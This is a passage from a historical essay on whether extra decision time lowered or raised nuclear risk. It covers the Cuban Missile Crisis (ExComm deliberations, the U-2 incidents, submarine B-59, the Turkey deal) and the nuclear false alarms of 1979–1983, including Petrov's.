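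The surprise-attack objection is harder to date. Robert Kennedy said that ExComm spent more of the first five days on the morality of a large country attacking a small one by surprise than on any other single matter. By his account, he passed his brother a note during the first discussions, saying he now knew how Japan's wartime leader, Hideki Tojo, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. Naftali and Zelikow, using a State Department lawyer's minutes, have him raising the Pearl Harbor comparison in ExComm on Friday. The tapes of Tuesday's meetings give a different impression of him. That evening he wondered aloud whether the United States could find a pretext for war, perhaps by arranging to "sink the *Maine* again or something". (The *Maine* was an American warship whose mysterious explosion in Havana harbour helped start the Spanish-American War.)

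### How far can we trust *Thirteen Days*?

The historian Sheldon Stern, who worked at the Kennedy Library, compared the memoirs with the tapes and concluded that *Thirteen Days* is badly misleading. He thinks Robert Kennedy was among the more aggressive members of ExComm and portrayed himself as more peaceful than he was. The remark about the *Maine* supports Stern's view, as does Robert Kennedy's suggestion, minutes earlier, that if war was coming anyway they should perhaps "get it over with, and take our losses".

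The book also contains smaller errors. Robert Kennedy wrote that General David Shoup of the Marines told the president on Friday that the president was in a bad fix. Kennedy wasn't in the room, and on the tape the speaker is LeMay. He also wrote that no official had suggested to the president that the Soviet build-up would include missiles, but on Tuesday Bundy reminded the president that John McCone, the head of the CIA, had expected them. These mistakes don't affect the main argument, but they are a reason to be careful with conversations that only Robert Kennedy reported.

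Stern's criticism strengthens one part of the Kennedys' case. If Robert Kennedy was talking about pretexts for war on Tuesday and opposing a surprise attack on Friday, his mind changed during the week. In the memoir, this change is less visible because he raises the Pearl Harbor objection from the beginning. It is unclear whether the debate changed his mind or he followed his brother, who was leaning towards the blockade by Thursday night.

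### The congressional leaders

On Monday 22 October, shortly before his speech, Kennedy briefed the leaders of Congress. They had not been through the week of debate, which makes them a rough comparison group. Several wanted stronger action. According to Robert Kennedy, who wasn't there but saw the president afterwards, Senators Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright urged him to go further than a blockade. The president later told his brother that the leaders had reacted much as ExComm did when it first heard about the missiles. In the December interview he said they would probably have reached his conclusion if they had spent the same five days on it.

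This is suggestive, but the two groups differed in more than how much time they had. Kennedy was telling the congressmen about a decision he had already made, so they could criticise it without being responsible for the alternative. An election was two weeks away, and looking weak on Cuba could lose them votes. The congressmen also lacked the staff work that McNamara and Rusk had. And the situation had changed since Tuesday, because some missiles might now be ready to fire.

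ExComm offers a better test of whether five days would have converted Russell and Fulbright. Dillon and Taylor were there from the first day, and on Friday they still wanted an air strike. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who joined the discussions during the week and heard the arguments for the blockade, also wanted one. George notes that in 1969 Acheson still believed a strike on the missile sites had been necessary and thought Kennedy had succeeded through remarkable luck. Kennedy seems to have been too confident that Congress would have come round.

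### Would an early strike have led to nuclear war?

One strong reason to think the six days changed the American choice is that Washington badly underestimated what was in Cuba. Coleman's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* compares the American estimates with the actual numbers at the end of October.

| Soviet forces in Cuba | American estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
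| Troops | 17,000 to 22,000 | About 42,000 |
| Medium-range missiles | 33 found | 42 |

Cuba also held hundreds of short-range missiles, some able to carry nuclear warheads. American intelligence could not tell whether any warheads were on the island. Three decades later, Soviet veterans disclosed that there had been, including warheads for short-range weapons meant for use against an invasion.

An air strike could fairly easily have led to an invasion. Taylor expected the bombing to take about five days, and McNamara thought it might set off a Cuban uprising that American troops would have to support. Kennedy said on Tuesday evening that once the United States had bombed all the aircraft, there wouldn't be much of an argument against invading. In an invasion, American troops would have met about twice as many Soviet soldiers as they expected, possibly with nuclear weapons. Historians disagree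 about whether the Soviet commander could have used those weapons without permission from Moscow.

Bombing the missiles might have started a nuclear war even without an invasion. If the Americans had found only 33 of the 42 missiles by the end of the month, an attack on 20 October would almost certainly have missed some. But an intelligence report that Kennedy read aloud on Friday estimated that crews could launch within 18 hours of a decision to fire. If they needed that long, they could not have fired during the first raid, but they might have done so during five days of bombing.

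They would also have needed a reason to fire. Rusk pointed out on Tuesday that launching those missiles would mean general nuclear war, which was a decision for the Soviet leadership. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles under pressure less than two weeks later, so perhaps he would have accepted a limited strike, or retaliated by blockading Berlin. But ignoring the deaths of hundreds of his own soldiers would have been harder for him than withdrawing missiles. Kennedy reasonably feared that an attack on Cuba would lead to an attack on Berlin, and then to nuclear war, although each step was uncertain.

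An early strike was probably much more dangerous than the blockade, but the American tapes cannot settle whether it would probably have led to nuclear war.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 Kennedy had approved a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, an operation the CIA had been working on for about a year. Fidel Castro's forces defeated the exiles within days. In the December interview Kennedy said that his advisers had been unanimous and "the advice was wrong". Robert Kennedy recalled that no senior official spoke against the plan. He later suggested appointing a devil's advocate whenever nobody objected, but thought the missile crisis had produced enough disagreement without one.

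The president hadn't always drawn that lesson. On the first evening of the missile crisis, he said the new missiles showed that the Bay of Pigs had been the right idea, if only "we had done it right". He was then criticizing how the invasion had been carried out, and by December his criticism had shifted to the advice.

The Bay of Pigs shows that a government can have plenty of time and still choose badly. But officials spent most of that year preparing one operation and much less of it deliberating about alternatives. In October 1962 the president had several days, and his advisers spent a good part of them attacking each other's plans.

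### Time, secrecy or disagreement?

The Kennedys tended to treat these as one thing. Robert Kennedy said that the time "to work secretly, quietly, privately" was essential. He then said that time was not enough, because a president needs to hear opposing opinions.

Secrecy was useful mainly because it gave ExComm more time. Edwin Martin, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, warned on Tuesday that the president would have to act immediately after any public announcement. McNamara expected the secret to last about a week. But keeping it meant that Kennedy couldn't consult most of his allies, and when he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on Thursday, he decided not to mention the photographs. ExComm therefore had to guess how the Soviets would react to being found out.

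Disagreement could be useful even in a single meeting. Robert Kennedy described a discussion in 1961 in which the military unanimously recommended sending troops to Laos through two small airports. Someone asked what would happen if the enemy captured the airports after only some of the troops had landed. The officers replied that the United States would have to destroy Hanoi and possibly use nuclear weapons. President Kennedy didn't send the troops, apparently because of that question.

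Most of the important questions about Cuba came up on the first day, so ExComm's willingness to argue was probably more important than the exact number of days. But officials needed time to find a legal justification for the blockade, work out how to stop a ship, and explain why a blockade was better than doing nothing or attacking. Two or three days might have been enough for that, since ExComm had a majority for the blockade by Thursday night. On Friday it lost that majority, so a deadline that morning could have produced a different decision from one on Thursday night. The group did not move steadily towards the safer choice.

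Long deliberation can also help people fool themselves. *Rationality at the Brink* (1978) argues that Kennedy persuaded himself that compromise would only make war more likely later, and so avoided an uncomfortable conflict between protecting American prestige and preventing war. The Friday tape is partial evidence against this, because he told the Chiefs plainly that none of his alternatives was satisfactory. Still, George points out that after a week of planning, nobody in ExComm had worked out how a blockade would make Khrushchev remove missiles that were already in Cuba.

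George also thinks that Kennedy's opinion of Khrushchev determined the choice. According to Robert Kennedy, the president believed from the start that Khrushchev was a rational man who would change course if he had enough time and saw American determination. If George is right, the week of debate mattered less, because a different president could have heard the same arguments and sided with Acheson.

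### The credit test

Kennedy had more time than he needed to act, so the first condition holds. The second probably holds too. The tape from Tuesday morning is good evidence that he favoured a strike at first, though he had not firmly committed to one, and a strike was more dangerous than a blockade.

The third condition is partly met. The extra days gave Kennedy a workable blockade plan and a chance to reconsider arguments he had already heard, but his view of Khrushchev and the growing readiness of the missiles may also have influenced his choice.

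The fourth is unproven because we don't know how Khrushchev would have responded to an early strike. It could have led to nuclear war, and the hidden Soviet forces make that more plausible than ExComm realised.

The week of secret deliberation probably added little danger compared with an early strike. Most American forces did not go on alert until the weekend, and the two sides were not yet confronting each other at sea. But the blockade began a longer confrontation, so its risks include whatever could have gone wrong after 22 October. Deliberation probably led Kennedy to a safer policy than he would have chosen on Wednesday, but the evidence from that week is too weak to show that it prevented a nuclear war.

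## Did the length of the Cuban crisis add danger?

The crisis probably became more dangerous the longer it lasted, mainly after Monday 22 October. For most of the previous week, ExComm had argued in secret while American forces stayed near their normal readiness. On the evening of the 22nd, Kennedy made the crisis public by announcing the blockade on television, and for the next six days both sides had nuclear forces on alert. Khrushchev also learned from the speech that the Americans had found his missiles, so his decision time began just as exposure time became much more dangerous. This makes the benefits and dangers of those six days hard to separate.

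### Forces on alert

Strategic Air Command, which controlled most American nuclear weapons, went to DEFCON 2, the alert level one step short of nuclear war. According to Coleman, it kept an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air around the clock and spread nearly 200 smaller B-47s over almost 30 military and civilian airfields. Scattering the bombers made them harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but it also meant more people were handling nuclear forces in unfamiliar conditions.

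The journalist Michael Dobbs lists some of the resulting mishaps in an article for HistoryNet. A fighter carrying a nuclear warhead crash-landed in Terre Haute, Indiana. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for a saboteur and set off an alarm that was the signal for interceptors in Wisconsin to take off. A computer glitch made American radar operators think a missile had been launched in the Gulf of Mexico. In Cuba, a truck in a Soviet cruise missile convoy fell into a ravine at night, and other soldiers in the convoy thought they were under attack. Each mishap would have needed several more mistakes to start a war, but every extra day on alert was another chance for enough mistakes to happen together.

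The missiles in Cuba were also becoming more dangerous. By Saturday 27 October the CIA counted five of the six medium-range sites as fully operational, up from perhaps two on 19 October. Overnight and into that morning, a Soviet convoy carried warheads from a depot south of Havana to one of the sites, giving it what it needed to fire eight one-megaton missiles at the United States. This made an air strike even riskier, but pressure for one was growing. That day the Joint Chiefs formally recommended that Kennedy bomb the sites and follow with an invasion within seven days.

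### Two U-2 flights

Several of the worst incidents happened on that same Saturday. The times below are for Washington, which was seven hours behind Moscow.

| Time, 27 October | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | An American ship detects active Soviet air-defence radar in Cuba |
| 4:00 a.m. | Captain Charles Maultsby's U-2 leaves Alaska for the North Pole |
| 11:20 a.m. | Soviet missiles shoot down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over Cuba |
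| About noon | Maultsby strays into Soviet airspace |
| 1:41 p.m. | McNamara learns about Maultsby |
| 2:03 p.m. | News arrives that Anderson is missing |
| 2:25 p.m. | Maultsby lands in Alaska |
| About 8 p.m. | Robert Kennedy meets the Soviet ambassador |
| 9:52 p.m. | The Soviet submarine B-59 surfaces |

The time of the shootdown comes from *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, by the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky (1962). The National Security Archive (2008), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected evidence about how it happened. On Friday evening Fidel Castro, expecting an American attack, persuaded the Soviet generals in Cuba to switch on their radars. American planners cancelled three other U-2 flights on Saturday but let Anderson's go ahead. He flew over an area near the US naval base at Guantanamo where Soviet troops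 had just moved nuclear cruise missiles.

General Leonid Garbuz, the deputy Soviet commander, later described the decision to fire. He thought Anderson had photographed the missile positions and would soon be gone. General Stepan Grechko, who ran the air defences, tried several times to find their commander, Issa Pliyev, but failed. They couldn't reach Moscow in time either. Pliyev had already asked Moscow more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes but received no answer. After a short pause, Grechko said they would take responsibility themselves.

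Khrushchev had been considering the American demands for almost five days by then, but his generals had only minutes to decide. Giving leaders more time doesn't give any to a subordinate whose target is flying away, and a longer crisis contains more of these hurried decisions. Moscow could have used some of its own time to answer Pliyev's request. The next day Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", since an agreement was emerging (Malinovsky, 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*).

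Maultsby was collecting air samples near the North Pole to monitor Soviet nuclear tests, a mission unrelated to Cuba, and the northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars. According to the National Security Archive (2008), Soviet fighters twice took off to intercept him. The US Air Force sent two fighters to guide him home, and because of the alert they carried nuclear-tipped missiles. American officers knew where Maultsby was because they were listening to Soviet air-defence communications, but they couldn't tell him without revealing that they were listening.

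McNamara heard about the flight more than an hour and a half after Maultsby crossed the border, and telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. By then Maultsby had run out of fuel and was gliding towards Alaska. The president had no decision time during the most dangerous part of the flight. Maultsby had made an ordinary navigation error, which would have mattered much less a month earlier. On 28 October Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, which might have pushed them to "a fateful step".

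### What happened on B-59?

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), their captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. The US Navy, which didn't know about these weapons, planned to signal submarines to surface by dropping small explosive charges. The State Department sent this procedure to Moscow on 24 October, but the submarine commanders say it never reached them.

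Captain Valentin Savitsky commanded one of the submarines, B-59. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also on board. In the popular version, Savitsky wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov stopped him. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as reported in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

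The witnesses disagree about much of this. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, gives his account in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He recalls that the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting. After about four hours of explosions, he says, Savitsky shouted that war might already have started and ordered an officer to get the nuclear torpedo ready. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

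Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive a different account in 2012, in which B-59 had already surfaced. American planes and ships startled Savitsky, who thought they were attacking and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, but in Orlov's account Savitsky gave it to that officer in person.

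Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke about it publicly he said nothing about his own role. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, recalled that an American plane turned on searchlights a second or so before it began firing. The light blinded Savitsky, the captain, so he couldn't give orders. When he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov said that Savitsky might have dived on instinct if he hadn't been blinded, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the attack was real. Arkhipov was angry that a newspaper had published Orlov's story, so he had a reason to leave out the torpedo.

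The evidence best supports the conclusion that Savitsky came close to treating the American signals as an attack, and that Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. It is less certain that Savitsky would have fired, or that a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to a general nuclear war. The danger is still worth taking seriously, because Savranskaya (2005), *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once.

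The long chase made the situation on B-59 more dangerous, but a short delay at the end may have prevented a disaster. The Americans used a tactic called "hunt to exhaustion", in which ships follow a submarine until its batteries run down. By Arkhipov's account the chase lasted three days, so Savitsky faced the searchlights with a tired crew and very little power. The delay came from the blocked stairway in Ketov's version and from the glare in Arkhipov's.

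### Khrushchev changes his mind

Khrushchev at first called the blockade piracy and, according to an American naval writer whom Arkhipov cites, threatened to have Soviet submarines destroy American ships. By Friday 26 October he was looking for a way out. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a long private letter, Khrushchev (1962) still insisted that the missiles were defensive. But he proposed that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, his ships would carry no weapons there and Soviet military specialists would no longer need to stay. He compared the crisis to a knot in a rope, which would become impossible to untie if both men kept pulling.

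Another day made agreement harder at first. On Saturday morning Moscow broadcast a second message, in which Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* shows that Kennedy's advisers were confused about which message was the real offer. Most of them urged Kennedy to reject the Turkish trade because they thought it would damage NATO, but he asked how else they were going to get the missiles out of Cuba.

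That evening he answered the two messages in different ways. In a formal letter, he accepted the terms that Khrushchev had implied on Friday. Meanwhile, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and gave him a private assurance about Turkey. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that Kennedy told him the United States would need four to five months to remove the Jupiters and could say nothing about it in public. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday morning. Two days later, according to Dobrynin (1962) in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but would not put it in writing.

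Most Americans didn't learn about this concession for decades. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy appears to refuse any trade. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that Sorensen, who edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that he had cut a "very explicit" statement that the Turkish missiles were part of the deal. Readers of the memoir could easily conclude that Khrushchev gave way because he had been given time to think about American strength, without knowing that he had also been given something he had asked for.

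The six days clearly helped Khrushchev find terms he could accept, but it's less clear that he needed all six days, or that more would have been better. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that taking time to find a way out was "very risky", and asked for an answer within a day. The incidents on Saturday may have frightened both leaders into settling. Khrushchev raised Maultsby's flight in the message that ended the confrontation. If the incidents did hasten the settlement, they increased the danger while they were happening but shortened the period in which another could occur.

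### Half a day to deliver a letter

Some of the exposure time came from slow messages. A messenger delivered Khrushchev's Friday letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff translated it and sent it by telegram, and it reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. For about eleven and a half hours, ships and submarines went on manoeuvring around each other while Kennedy didn't know that Khrushchev had offered a way out, and the delay didn't help anyone deliberate.

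By the weekend both leaders were using public announcements to save time. Kennedy's Saturday reply went to Moscow by telegram at 8:05 p.m., and the White House also gave it to the Soviet embassy and the press (heading of Kennedy, 1962, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*). Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance on Radio Moscow, and Kennedy answered the broadcast before he had received the official text (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). Radio was fast, but the leaders couldn't use it for a secret promise about Turkey, so they still needed Dobrynin for that.

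On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), they explained that quick and reliable communication could reduce the danger of nuclear war through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. The link opened on 30 August. It was a telex machine that sent written messages, as DW's *Ukraine war* explains, not the red telephone many people imagine. An American general later remembered McNamara shouting on Black Saturday (27 October 1962) that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not exist yet.

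A hotline in 1962 could have saved most of the eleven and a half hours. It would not have helped Grechko, who couldn't find his own commander, or Savitsky, who couldn't contact naval headquarters.

### A simple model of waiting

The arithmetic for the fifth condition of the credit test compared two fixed options. A fuller model lets the decision improve gradually during the wait. Let *q*(*T*) be the chance that a decision taken after *T* days leads to disaster, and let *h* be the daily chance of disaster by accident. Leaders get through the wait with probability exp(−*hT*), so the total risk is

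1 − (1 − *q*(*T*)) × exp(−*hT*).

Suppose that

*q*(*T*) = 0.05 + 0.25 × exp(−0.5*T*) and *h* = 0.01.

In this example, an immediate decision has a 30% chance of leading to disaster. Deliberation lowers that chance quickly at first and then more slowly, but never below 5%. These numbers are invented to show the shape of the curve, and nobody knows the real values for 1962.

With these numbers, the total risk is 30% at day 0, about 12% at day 6 and about 17% at day 13. It is lowest shortly after day 5. After that, more deliberation hardly improves the decision, but the danger of an accident keeps growing. After about a month, the total risk is as high as it was at day 0.

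The best length of wait depends heavily on *h*, the daily risk of an accident. The next table changes only *h* and keeps the same *q*(*T*).

| Days before deciding | Total risk if *h* = 0.1% | Total risk if *h* = 1% | Total risk if *h* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 14% | 16% | 22% |
| 6 | 7% | 12% | 31% |
| 13 | 6% | 17% | 50% |

Secret deliberation before an alert is like the 0.1% column, where a second week adds almost no risk. Time on alert is more like the other two columns. At a 5% daily risk, leaders who take six days to think do slightly worse than leaders who act immediately, even though they make a much better decision. ExComm did most of its deliberating in secret before the alert, while Khrushchev did his during it.

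Even the time Kennedy spent deliberating in secret had a drawback, because Soviet crews kept working on the missiles. It also didn't help Khrushchev reconsider, since he thought his plan was still secret. Kennedy might have let Khrushchev start reconsidering sooner by privately showing Gromyko the photographs on 18 October, before the forces went on alert. But Khrushchev could have used the warning to finish the missiles faster, or he could have announced them first, which would have made it harder for him to back down.

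The model is too simple. It treats the daily risk as constant, but crews got more tired and more missiles became ready. Dobbs writes that the risks of high alert "increased exponentially" as the crisis went on. It is plausible that they rose, but no one has measured the increase.

The model also leaves out accidents that happen after leaders have decided, but in 1962 the forces did not stand down on 28 October. Strategic Air Command's readiness peaked on 4 November, with 1,749 bombers and 182 missiles ready to attack the Soviet Union. The governments didn't agree to end the blockade until 20 November. Soviet warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, so the National Security Archive's *CIA map, "Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba"* (2022) puts the length of the crisis at 59 days instead of 13. The daily risk presumably fell a great deal after Khrushchev's broadcast, but a total for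 only the thirteen days leaves out some of the risk.

### Luck and restraint

McNamara had often called the crisis the best managed of the previous 50 years, but in later remarks on the Carnegie Endowment's website, he says that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war "solely" because they were lucky. He gives four examples of how badly the two sides had misjudged each other. The Soviets and Cubans expected an American invasion that he insists Kennedy never intended. The Americans thought the Soviets would never send nuclear warheads abroad. The Soviets thought they could install the missiles in secret and that the United States would then accept them. And most of Kennedy's advisers recommended an attack, mistakenly believing that Cuba had no warheads and that the Soviets wouldn't fight back anywhere. McNamara later learned that Cuba had about 160 warheads.

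His last example partly counts against the word "solely". Kennedy had the same faulty intelligence as his advisers and still didn't attack. He also held back after Anderson's death, when the military was pressing him to let American planes return fire. Khrushchev gave up the missiles even though this infuriated Castro, who had urged him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. The Cold War International History Project (2024) credits "luck and restraint" together, which fits these events better. Khrushchev's son, who was not a neutral judge, also credited both leaders in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved the World*.

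The two leaders' restraint did little to protect against incidents lower in the chain of command. Neither of them knew what was happening on B-59. If Arkhipov did calm Savitsky, that was restraint too, but Washington and Moscow were lucky that he was on that submarine and not one of the other three.

Leaders could have relied a little less on luck. After Maultsby's flight, McNamara ordered back a second U-2 that was on its way to the North Pole and cancelled all the air-sampling missions. He could have cancelled them on Monday, when the alert began, but nobody at the top of the Pentagon or the White House had thought about them.

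## What decided the nuclear false alarms that lasted only minutes?

In the four best-known nuclear false alarms, between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian officers had minutes to work out what was happening. Kennedy, by comparison, had six days to choose a response in the Cuban Missile Crisis. In most of the false alarms, the officers checked the warning against a second source of information, found that the two didn't match, and stood down.

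### The minutes in a missile attack

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms of June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), puts the flight time of a land-based missile from the Soviet Union to the United States at about 30 minutes. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how soon satellites can detect a launch. The other times below come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

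| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile between the continents | 30 minutes |
| Launch until an American satellite can see the exhaust | 1 minute |
| Warning of a land-based attack from satellites | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Warning from the northern radars alone | 15 minutes |
| Warning of missiles from submarines near the US coast | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Time for the president to decide whether to retaliate | 3 to 7 minutes |

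The president gets only a small part of the half hour. Officers must first judge whether the warning is real, and then someone must reach the president and explain the options. After the president chooses, the order must reach the missile crews in time for them to launch before the warheads arrive.

In 1980, officers at four American command posts judged warnings by telephone conference. They began with a missile display conference. If the threat looked possible, they called a threat assessment conference with more senior officers, and finally a missile attack conference with the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four warnings reached a threat assessment conference, and none reached a missile attack conference.

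The first of those four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, an assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 4 a.m. Odom later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

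Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, which makes decision time particularly short. Missiles in silos can't move, so a president who waits may lose them. A president willing to lose them and retaliate later with submarines doesn't face that deadline. But waiting is also risky, because the first warheads might destroy the command posts or kill the president.

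### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a huge Soviet attack got into the live computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. According to the National Security Archive, test software had moved into the live display, though many accounts say someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later said the exact failure could not be replicated.

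Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memo to President Carter, part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed details that didn't fit a real attack. NORAD's staff saw inconsistencies after about a minute, because their satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

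By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown wrote within days of the alarm and had access to the people involved, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

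The next step would have been to bring in Carter, but the officers decided they didn't need to. That worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. In a message published by the National Security Archive, he complained that the world could be "on the brink of a precipice" without the president knowing.

Brown also assured Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data entered the system as real data on two consecutive days. Officers recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted.

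### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Washington time, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs what happened from documents that disagree on some details.

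| Time, 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
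| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers had three good reasons to doubt the screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't change as they would in an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. But NORAD's staff couldn't see what their own system was sending to the other command posts, so although they could say there were no missiles, they couldn't explain the warning.

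The check against the sensors took about three minutes, but the alarm lasted 33. Hart and Goldwater say that the Pentagon's duty officer called the second conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, because he thinks officers followed their checklists when they could have stopped much earlier. He also thinks it might have helped if the checklist had let them say they didn't trust the display. The Pacific Command's plane took off 23 minutes after NORAD first reported that its sensors were clear, so the extra time led to more military activity but didn't improve anyone's judgement.

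On 6 June NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers reappeared. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended. NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records a new rule that Strategic Air Command must have either confidence from NORAD or direct sensor data before taking such steps.

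One story suggests the White House came closer to a decision than the command posts did. Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, later wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, and the story fits the June timeline better. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski may have been preparing to wake the president well after NORAD knew its sensors were clear.

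Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to unleashing nuclear war. They pointed out that starting the bombers' engines was reversible, and that civilian and military leaders controlled many further steps. Congress's auditors at the GAO were less reassuring. They wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are at least partly compatible, since forces could react too early without anybody launching a missile.

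### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Petrov told The Washington Post that alarms went off and a panel flashed the word "Start" (*I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut*, 1999). The satellites reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

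Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives three reasons for Stanislav Petrov's decision to report the alarm as false. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. But the radars could not have helped much at first, because they would also have shown nothing in the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that they gave at most 15 minutes' warning, half as much as the satellites.

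Petrov had to rely mainly on his judgement and on what he already believed about American strategy. He told RFE/RL, "I had a funny feeling in my gut". His belief about American strategy was a kind of preparation that let him decide quickly, without much deliberation.

Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. Soviet engineers had chosen a low viewing angle to reduce such errors, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that one of the two would always be free of reflections.

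Petrov couldn't launch anything, though he is often credited with saving the world. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, thinks Petrov made the right decision but probably didn't prevent a war. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm. Podvig also says the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. Its leaders might have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces, but they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, disagreed. According to the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, he thought that leaders who were told an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to respond "would make a decision to retaliate".

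Podvig's argument is stronger because he explains how the Soviet system was supposed to work. But leaders sometimes depart from procedures, and the alarm came less than a month after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. Petrov's report probably removed some danger, but nobody can say how much.

### January 1995: one Norwegian rocket

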